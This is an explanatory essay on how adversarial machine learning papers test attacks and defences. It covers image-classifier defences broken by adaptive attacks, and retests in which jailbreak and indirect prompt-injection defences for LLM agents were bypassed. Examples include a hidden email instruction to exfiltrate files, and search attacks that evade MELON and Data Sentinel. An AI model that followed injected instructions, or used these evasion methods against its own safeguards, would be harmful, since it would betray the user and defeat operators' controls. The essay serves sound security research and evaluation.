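# How adversarial machine learning papers test attacks and defences, and what their incentives reward

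## What attack and defence papers claim and how they test it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning models fail, and how to prevent it. Most of its papers are attack papers or defence papers. An attack paper presents a method for producing inputs that a model handles wrongly. A defence paper presents a change to a model, or to the software around it, that is intended to make such inputs harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US standards agency NIST, also catalogues attacks that corrupt a model's training data or extract private records from it. Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections work only through the inputs to the finished model.

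### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes), labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then calculated whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would increase the classifier's error, and moved each value a tiny step in the direction that increased the error. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person still sees the same panda. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the step was too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

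Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change can matter. A classifier computes weighted sums over many input values. If there are *n* values, the weights have average size *m*, and the attacker shifts every value by ε in whichever direction helps, the sum moves by ε × *m* × *n*. No single value moves by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of values, which is large for a photograph.

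Later papers usually fix the size of the permitted change in advance. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual rule lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, which papers write as ε = 8/255. A value of 100 can therefore become anything from 92 to 108. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), the most commonly reported task on RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by robustness, applies this limit to CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

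Without a limit on how much an attack may change an image, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog and count the classifier's new label as an error. The limit stands in for "still looks like the same thing", and researchers know it is only a rough substitute. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give two definitions of an adversarial example. The first is any input crafted to fool a network, which they call correct but hard to formalise. The second is a misclassified input within distance ε of an original, which is easy to formalise but incomplete. Papers on images mostly test the second.

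Language models brought jailbreaks and prompt injections. A developer trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the user an answer anyway. In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and a stranger's message contains hidden instructions to send private files elsewhere. If the assistant follows them, the stranger has attacked the user without addressing the assistant directly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intentions the attacker defeats, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include attacks by the user, and call the stranger's email an "indirect" prompt injection.

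The field's attention shifted from image classifiers to language models around 2023, and its testing methods did not transfer well. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that with images, the attacker had a clear goal (a wrong label), a clear limit on changes to the image (8/255) and a clear score (accuracy on a test set), and algorithms that needed little compute found damaging inputs better than any human did. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, so a person or program has to judge each response. A distance limit makes little sense for text, since the developer wants the model to withhold a dangerous answer however the user words the request. Automatic search is also slow, because text consists of discrete words, which an algorithm cannot adjust in tiny steps as it can colour values. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, a well-known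 method, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a snippet of 20 tokens (word fragments). As of 2025, skilled people working by trial and error still routinely beat the algorithms.

### An imaginary attack paper

Suppose a team has invented a new way of jailbreaking chatbots and wants to publish it. The team first needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. Here the attacker wants answers to requests that the chatbot would normally refuse, and can change only the user's prompt.

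What the attacker knows depends mostly on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would alter the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker also sees the probabilities behind the output or just the finished text. The imaginary team chooses access to the finished text alone, because that is all an ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot gets.

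Next come the test items. The team takes 100 harmful requests from a public list. It could have written its own, or dropped some.

The target model is the system under attack, and a brand name is not enough to identify it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, count the model's settings as part of the target: the system prompt (standing instructions an operator places before the user's prompt), the temperature (how random the choice of words is) and the maximum length of a reply. A research team may also build its attack prompts on one model and then try them on another, which researchers call a transfer attack.

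The team also sets an attempt budget of 50 tries per request and counts a request as a success if any try works. Another team might allow one try, or ten thousand.

The judge decides what counts as a successful attack. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, it is a function that takes a response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that searches the response for refusal phrases, or a second language model given written grading instructions. The imaginary team uses a language model, which is cheap and fast but sometimes wrong.

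Finally the team picks a baseline, an older jailbreaking method to compare with its own, and runs both. The judge marks 65 of the 100 requests as successes for the new method and 40 for the old one. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved:

ASR = goals counted as achieved ÷ goals attempted

The headline result is therefore 65% against 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues use the same two numbers in a hypothetical study and ask what a reader may conclude from them. The judge did mark more successes for the new method. But the claim that the new method is better extends to other requests, and usually to other models, and it depends on every choice the team made in producing the two percentages.

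### An imaginary defence paper

A second team has found a training method that should make image classifiers harder to fool. In its threat model, the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255 and has white-box access, including full knowledge of the defence.

Assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works follows an old rule in security, Kerckhoffs' principle. Under this rule, a designer assumes that the enemy knows the system and keeps secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning and adds a practical reason: a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, while the reverse does not hold.

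The test items are 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the target model is the team's own classifier. The attempt budget is now a limit on computation, perhaps 100 steps of automatic search per image. Judging is trivial because the label is either right or wrong. The baselines are an undefended classifier and an earlier defence.

Without any attack, the new classifier gets 900 of the 1,000 images right, a clean accuracy of 90%. The team then runs two attacks separately, and each causes errors on 300 of those 900 images, leaving 600 correct, or 60%. If only 100 images fall to both attacks, then 500 fall to at least one, and the classifier withstands both attacks on only 400.

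Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right when an attacker can alter each one within the allowed limits, so the figure to report is 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting image by image in this way. Even 40% is probably too high. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the ranking, counts an image towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under *every* permitted change, and two attacks do not try every change. Adding a third attack could lower the figure but not raise it, so attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy.

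Authors who defend a language model usually report an attack success rate (ASR) instead, and want it to be low. They might write that a filter cuts the ASR of known jailbreaks from 65% to 2%.

Either way, the number depends on which attacks the authors run. A static attack is one that its makers fixed in advance, without reference to the defence under test, such as a stock list of last year's jailbreak prompts. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence. Standard search software with its default settings falls between the two, because it searches against the defended model, but nobody has asked how the defence might mislead the search. Both Carlini and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues treat that as falling short of an adaptive test.

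Most attacks on image classifiers follow gradients to find adversarial images. Some defences happen to scramble those gradients, an effect known as gradient masking, so the search fails even though the adversarial images still exist. An attacker who understands the defence can recover a usable direction by querying the model from outside or by giving the search a different quantity to maximise, and robust accuracy then collapses. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published language model defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers.

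### One success against no successes

Write *f* for a classifier, *x* for an image whose true class is *y*, and Δ for the set of changes that the threat model permits. The two kinds of paper then make claims of different shapes:

- Attack: there is some δ in Δ for which *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*.
- Defence: for every δ in Δ, *f*(*x* + δ) = *y*.

An attacker establishes the first claim by producing one δ. Anyone with the model can check it quickly, and it does not matter how the attacker found it or how many attempts failed first, provided the search stayed within the stated conditions. If robustness is claimed only for changes below a certain size, a larger change that fools the model may be worth publishing, but Carlini and colleagues would not count it as a break.

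(An attack paper with a headline of "65% against 40%" has gone beyond this. One success shows that a weakness exists. It cannot show how common the weakness is, or that one method finds it more often than another.)

The defence claim covers every member of Δ, which is far too large to test exhaustively. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Under the 8/255 rule, each value can take up to 17 whole-number settings, so one image has up to about 10<sup>3780</sup> permitted versions. According to *RobustBench*, computing robust accuracy exactly for limits of this type is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no one has a fast general method for it. For a jailbreak defence, Δ is roughly everything a person could type.

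Random sampling is not much help in finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and so probably couldn't tell the system from a perfect one. An attacker who searches for the failure deliberately may find it within hours.

Testing cannot show that a defence will withstand every attack. Researchers who propose a defence can only attack it as hard as they know how and report that they failed to break it. Athalye and colleagues write that a defence evaluation exists "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG". How strongly that failure supports the defence depends on how good the attacks were, and the people making them have usually just spent months hoping that the defence works.

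Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, finds the same asymmetry throughout computer security. Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that an arbitrary system is secure, because a clean record may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet. Defence claims can still be scientific. A single counterexample can refute "This method is sufficient to stop such attacks" if the attacks are precisely specified. For example, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%.

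For some classifiers, researchers can prove mathematically that no permitted change alters the label of a given image. These certified defences give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. The lower bound is often far too pessimistic, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues judged that the best uncertified defences appeared orders of magnitude more robust. A certificate also covers only the images researchers have checked, and only changes within the threat model's limit. Rando and colleagues see little hope of similar proofs for language models, because a proof would need a formal definition of harm and a defined set of permitted inputs, and jailbreak research has neither.

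## How often image classifier defences were broken

Three studies published between 2017 and 2020 retested 32 defences, all but one of them for image classifiers, and 30 failed at least in part. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, co-wrote all three. The studies differ in how they chose defences and in what they counted as a failure, so the total combines results that are not strictly comparable.

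### Ten detectors, 2017

Nobody had yet managed to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, so several research groups were trying to detect them instead. A detector rejects any image that looks tampered with. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the code was not public.

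They began with an attacker who does not know that the detector exists, then moved to one who knows everything about it. Their main score was the average size of the change an attacker needs to fool both the classifier and the detector. A detector adds some robustness if it forces the attacker to make bigger changes.

Against a fully informed attacker, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. One detector had caught 98.5% of the MNIST adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made without trying to evade it. When they attacked the defended model directly, they succeeded on every image with changes that were only 10% larger on average.

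Another detector relied on a real statistical difference between adversarial digits and ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to pixels near the border of MNIST images, which are almost always exactly zero but which the usual attacks had changed. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. Even on MNIST, an attack went undetected if it didn't change the parts of the image the detector relied on.

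The hardest of the ten detectors to break used randomness. It ran the classifier many times, switching off different parts of the network each time, and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a defence that caught most attacks. They found that the quantity their search was optimising varied too much in scale for the search to work. They replaced it with an average over many fixed versions of the randomised network, which pushed the search towards images that fooled all of them, and the success rate rose to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the change to the image had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but it was still invisible to a person. They called this the only detector "not completely broken".

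### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

Athalye and colleagues took their defences from the 13 defence papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They name three of the other four. Two of these offered proofs, and one claimed only black-box security.

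Athalye and colleagues fully broke six of the nine defences and partly broke one, keeping to the threat model in each paper. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six fully broken defences. Three of those six papers also proposed combining their new technique with adversarial training, but the figures here are for the technique alone. The partly broken defence, which redraws each digit with a generative model before classifying it, kept 55% accuracy.

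All seven defences masked their gradients, which left the attacker's search without a useful direction. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, "obfuscated gradients", for cases where the design of the defence causes the masking.

### How a search can miss an adversarial example

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates how the classifier's error changes with each input value, changes the input slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings the result back within the permitted limit if necessary, and repeats.

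Suppose an image is a single number *x*, the original is *x* = 0, and the attacker may change *x* to any value between −1 and 1. The classifier computes a margin, *m*(*x*) = 0.5 − *x*, and gives the right label as long as the margin is positive. Every allowed *x* above 0.5 is an adversarial example. The slope of the margin is −1 everywhere, so an attack that lowers the margin in steps of 0.2 increases *x* to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the margin is −0.1 and the label is wrong.

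Now a defender rounds *x* to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classifying it. This removes no adversarial examples, because every *x* above 0.5 rounds to 0.6 or more and is still misclassified. But the rounding turns the margin into a staircase with zero slope on each stair, so the attack never moves from *x* = 0, however many steps it has. An honest researcher would therefore wrongly record this image as robust.

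A jagged function can also send the search the wrong way. One example is *m*(*x*) = 0.5 − *x* + 0.05 sin(100*x*), the original line with a fine ripple added. The ripple never shifts the margin by more than 0.05, so everything above 0.55 is still adversarial. But the slope is now −1 + 5 cos(100*x*), and the ripple dominates it. At *x* = 0 the slope is +4, so the attack steps left to −0.2. The slope there is about +1, so it steps left again to −0.4, where the slope is about −4.3. That sends it back to −0.2, and it alternates between those two points for ever.

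An attacker who understands what has gone wrong can get past both obstacles. For the staircase, the attacker uses a substitute gradient. They run the real defence, rounding included, to get the output, but calculate the slope as if rounding had returned its input unchanged. Because the rounded number is always close to *x*, the substitute slope of −1 is roughly right over longer distances, and the attack reaches 0.6 in three steps. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

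For the ripple, the attacker can compare the margin 0.2 to the left with the margin 0.2 to the right. From *x* = 0 the margins are about 0.65 and 0.35, so the attack should go right. The underlying line falls by 0.4 between the two points and the ripple can distort the comparison by at most 0.1, so the comparison always gives the correct direction. The attack again needs three steps.

The real cases in 2018 followed the same pattern. One paper proposed thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so the encoded value changes in jumps. It reported 50% accuracy under attack for the encoding alone. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% by using a substitute gradient. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so the gradient differed on every run. Its authors had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible".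 Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step of their attack, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

Gradient masking often leaves traces in a paper's own results. A black-box attack should never do better than a white-box one, many small steps should beat one big step, and an attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. The thermometer encoding paper reported that, when combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy against the paper's white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial images made on a different model. The black-box attack did more damage, so something was wrong with the white-box attack.

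### Thirteen defences, 2020

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defence papers that included such an attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were robust, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from three leading machine learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and published the results for every defence on their initial list. Twelve were for images and one was for speech recognition.

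Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences. Their abstract suggests that every defence team had tried an adaptive attack, but Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, puts the number at ten. Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to all thirteen teams, and twelve replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

In this study, a defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell substantially below the original claim, so the term covers a wide range of outcomes. The figures below are accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit is about 8/255 for every defence except the ensemble trained for variety, where it is about a third of that.

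| Defence | Original paper | Retest by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network with deliberately useless gradients, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several classifiers trained to disagree in varied ways | 48.4% | 0% |
| Several classifiers combined through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Blending other images into the input before classifying it | about 57% | 43.9% |
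| A separate adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

The first three defences kept almost no accuracy under attack. The blending defence kept 43.9%, but the underlying model scored 42.5% without blending, so blending added only 1.4 percentage points. The class detectors kept 37%, which is real robustness but less than ordinary adversarial training provides.

### Why the authors' own attacks fell short

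Some of the original attacks stopped too early. The varied ensemble paper ran its main attacks for ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence without any new ideas. They tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack from different starting points brought it to 7%, and a different kind of search, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero.

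Other teams also mishandled randomness when testing their defences. The blending defence mixes different images into the input on every run. The paper that introduced it tested it by averaging several finished adversarial images, each made with an attack that did not work well. Averaging unsuccessful adversarial images rarely produces a successful one. An attacker needs to average the slope over several runs at every step, so that the search has a steady direction.

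The subtlest mistakes were in choosing what an attack should maximise. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the class-detector defence to hold, and wrote that its authors "seemed to have done everything right". The defence labels an image with the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its authors tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. The search can do this by raising every detector's score equally, including the right one's, which leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score *relative to* the highest of the others. Trying all nine wrong classes for each image cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

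Their general rule is that any increase in a good objective brings the attack closer to success. Without that property, even a perfect search may not produce a successful attack.

Changing the attack's objective can also defeat a detector that catches standard attacks. One of the thirteen defences added random noise to each image and rejected it if the classifier's scores shifted in an unusual way. Standard attacks either make the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label or stop just after the label flips, and the detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary picture from another class and altered the image under attack until its scores matched that picture's. The defence paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Matching the scores cut it to 17% for the version with one source of noise, and averaging over the noise as well cut it to zero.

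Designing an adaptive attack is therefore closer to debugging than to running a test suite. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed which component the defence depended on, and tried the simplest gradient attack that included it. If the attack failed, they looked for the reason and changed one thing. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. One team had added four goals into a single objective without adjusting their weights, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first had outweighed the rest. Other teams had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated".

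Carlini had expected the study to show clear progress. In his essay he credits the field for trying, but he was troubled that defences were failing in much the same way as in 2018, even though their authors now argued at length that they were not masking gradients. He suggests three causes: good evaluations are hard, conferences lack qualified reviewers for the 50 to 100 defence papers that each big one receives, and authors who break their own defence have nothing to publish.

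### An impossible result, 2024

Four years later, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) described a defence paper that one of the top computer security conferences had just accepted. The defence paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

No classifier can do that. Any pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so this attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. The classifier must then give them all the same label, and with ten kinds of digit it will be right about 10% of the time. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). The authors explained that their defence removed noise from the images. Carlini replied that in that case, leaving the images alone would have been a stronger attack than the ones they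 used.

The cause was an error in the evaluation code. The authors had used a substitute gradient, the standard tool against gradient masking, for part of their defence where the real gradient would have made the attack stronger. Carlini changed one line to remove it, and accuracy fell to 0%. The authors said that their code release had been incomplete and added a component that the paper had not described. The new component contained a rounding step, like the staircase above, so the evaluation now needed a substitute gradient but didn't have one. Carlini again changed one line and broke the defence. Several weeks later the authors sent a third version, which he broke by disabling a single line.

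Carlini mostly criticises the reviewing. He accepts that most security defences get broken sooner or later, but thinks a reviewer should have seen from the paper's own graphs that this one was flawed. The year before, the same conference had accepted a paper with results for an attacker who could change each pixel by 2.5, although pixel values only ranged from 0 to 1. By then Carlini had, by his own count, broken more than 30 published defences, and he offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one at a top security conference before he did.

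### Retests since 2025

Automation is the obvious thing to try when there are so many papers and so few people willing to check them, despite what Tramèr and colleagues had concluded. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave the job to AI agents, language models that could read a defence's code, write an attack, run it and revise it. The researchers searched almost all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv over ten years and narrowed these down to 211 defences with public code and reasonably different designs. They got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave the agents 51 implementations to attack.

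*AutoAdvExBench* counts a defence as broken if an agent pushes accuracy below half of its normal level. In the first version of the study, the best agent broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. In the final version, which includes newer models, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and the strongest combination of agents broke 37%.

The agents' failure to break 63% of the defences doesn't show that those defences are robust. In the first version, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old release did not have. The successes are not conclusive either, since the team may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings for them. All of these agents are also now well over a year old.

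More recent evidence comes mainly from defence authors testing their own work. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), a good example of candour, presents a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports 39.6% accuracy under an attack that ignores its detector. When the authors adapted the attack to evade the detector too, accuracy dropped to 27.2%, compared with 0.3% with no defence. Placing ten times as much weight on evasion made the attack weaker and raised accuracy to 34.7%, so testing only the heavier weight would have made the defence look stronger.

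*DIGN* (2026) reports about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a defence that adds random noise. Its authors tested the defence with both a substitute-gradient attack and a black-box search that averages over the noise, which is more than most authors did in 2018. But the substitute-gradient attack ran for only 20 steps and switched the noise off while searching for adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues would have wanted to vary both choices. The defence may well be sound, but an independent retest would be stronger evidence than another attack by the same team.

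### What survived

Two of the nine defences from 2018 held up, and both were forms of adversarial training. In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the model's weights θ to make its average error on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the average *worst-case* error small:

minimise over θ the average, over training images (*x*, *y*), of max<sub>δ in Δ</sub> *L*(θ; *x* + δ, *y*)

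Here *L* is the error (the "loss") and Δ is again the set of permitted changes. The developer approximates the inner maximum by running PGD against the current model, then trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels and runs the attack again on the updated model.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the best-known version, by Madry and colleagues, with changes of up to about 8/255, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 47%. They could not invalidate the claims made for it, and they noted that Madry and colleagues had already checked for all the warning signs of gradient masking. The other defence that survived had a reported accuracy of only 16% at about half that limit, and the retest found 15%. It survived largely because its authors had run a strong attack themselves and reported the poor result.

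Adversarial training depends on the attack used in the training loop. If that attack is too weak to find adversarial examples, the model never learns to resist them. Several teams added their own defence to adversarial training and did worse than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from a claimed 80% accuracy under attack to 30%. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. With adversarial training, its accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 32%, while the same type of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone.

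*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still held up under testing but had not become a general solution. It works poorly for large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few.

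## How often language model defences were broken

Language model defences have done about as badly in retests as image defences. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking all twelve defences they chose, most of them with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. They think testing standards had fallen since the work on images, because researchers defending language models often went back to fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran an optimiser such as GCG without adapting it to the defence.

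### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The twelve defences belong to four families:

- Three change the wording around the model's input. Spotlighting marks off trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that an optimiser has tuned to block harmful requests.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
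- Four use a separate classifier to block suspicious text before or after it passes through the model: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about: Data Sentinel and MELON.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injections.

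Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradient, reinforcement learning, search and human. Each repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the responses and uses the most promising prompts to write new ones. Gradient attacks use the model's weights to choose word fragments. The team considers them unreliable on text and ran one only against RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes the prompts and is rewarded in training for those that come closest to success. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts using scores from a critic model, with up to 800 queries for each scenario.

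For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they expected to work best, and they checked the successes by hand because automated judges make mistakes. They set no firm limit on computation, which is not a fair assumption for every threat model. The search attack often needed little computation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, the median successful search took at most 46 queries against any defence.

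The reinforcement learning attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% against RPO and 100% against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ. MetaSecAlign had reported an ASR of 2%, which the search attack raised to 96%. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and flags the text if the model fails. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that this method missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time and made the protected model do a task other than the user's. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as an undefended model.

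The remaining seven defences can all be wrapped around the same agent, which makes them easier to compare. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office chores while some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo comes with static attacks only. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, static attack | ASR, search attack |
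|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

Several of these defences barely stopped even the static attack. The lowest static attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues mention for the prompting defences, 1%, comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which has its own built-in defence and already had a rate of 5% without Spotlighting. The static test was most misleading for PIGuard and MELON, because the static attack never succeeded against them and the search attack usually did.

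PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues are not sure that it would still resist attacks as well if retuned to raise fewer false alarms. The search also received the classifiers' confidence scores, which an outside attacker might not have.

A useless defence can look perfect against a static attack, because the attack may fail even when there is no defence. On GPT-5 Mini without a defence, the attack success rate was 0% for the static attack and 75% for the search attack.

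Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the material it was reading rather than from the user, so MELON flags an injection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, an automated search given no information about MELON still succeeded in 76% of cases, because it happened to find injections that took effect only in the real run. When Nasr and colleagues included a full description of MELON, the search quickly focused on such injections, and the attack success rate rose to 95%.

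People with long experience of breaking defences still published ones that failed. David Wagner, who co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 retests of image defences, also co-wrote StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote both StruQ and the study that broke it.

### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants tried to hijack an agent in AgentDojo by writing text for it to read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Every challenge was solved by at least one participant.

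On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack had tried, the search succeeded in 20 (69%) and people collectively succeeded in all 29. This compares one run of the search with the combined attempts of often hundreds of people, and Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have helped the search considerably. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. So the search was roughly as good as a strong individual, and at least part of the crowd's advantage probably came from its size. The gap may have narrowed since, because the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its prompts and much stronger models now exist.

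Participants in the competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. These counts are hard to interpret because shorter prompts scored more points, which gave participants a reason to keep trimming prompts that already worked. Some of the successes may therefore be shortened versions of the same attack.

Success rates per submission were far lower than the headline figures. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, so MELON evidently made the attack much harder for most people. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. This is probably because different people worked on the two challenges, or because some of them reused prompts that had already succeeded, rather than because Spotlighting helped the attackers.

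Nasr and colleagues recommend that defence authors spend some time attacking their own defences by hand and make it easy for outsiders to do the same. They also want companies to tell human testers which defences are in place, although testers in the paper's own competition were not told.

### Why the rates cannot rank the defences

Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates may not be comparable across defences. They mostly followed each original paper's test, so "success" had several meanings. Against StruQ, an attack succeeded if the model printed a set phrase. Against Circuit Breakers, the model had to give a harmful answer to a request from HarmBench, a public list. On AgentDojo, the agent had to carry out the attacker's task. The attacks and the effort behind them also differed, so success rates of 100% against StruQ and 71% against PIGuard don't show that PIGuard is the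 better defence.

Even on AgentDojo alone, the ranking of the defences depends on the target model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting did worst of the seven wrapped defences, with an attack success rate of 99%. With GPT-5 Mini it did best, at 47%, while Protect AI's detector did worst, at 81%, higher than the 75% with no defence. Some of this may be chance, since Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per scenario and results varied a good deal between runs. They also expect a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini more thoroughly. The study gives good evidence that people can get past each defence, but much weaker evidence about which one an operator should install.

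### How much difference adaptation makes

A retest may produce a high attack success rate (ASR) simply because its attack is stronger than the original one, even if the attacker did not take the defence into account. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a stronger attack from the effect of adapting to the defence for two of the eight prompt injection defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 test cases, a white-box attacker and agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Six of the defences suited both agents, and two suited only the Vicuna agent.

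Every adaptive attack in the study succeeded more than 50% of the time. Without a defence, plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent but only 9% on the Llama agent. An optimised attack on the defended Llama agent could therefore succeed far more often than a plain injection on the undefended one, so the rise from 9% reflects optimisation as well as adaptation to the defence.

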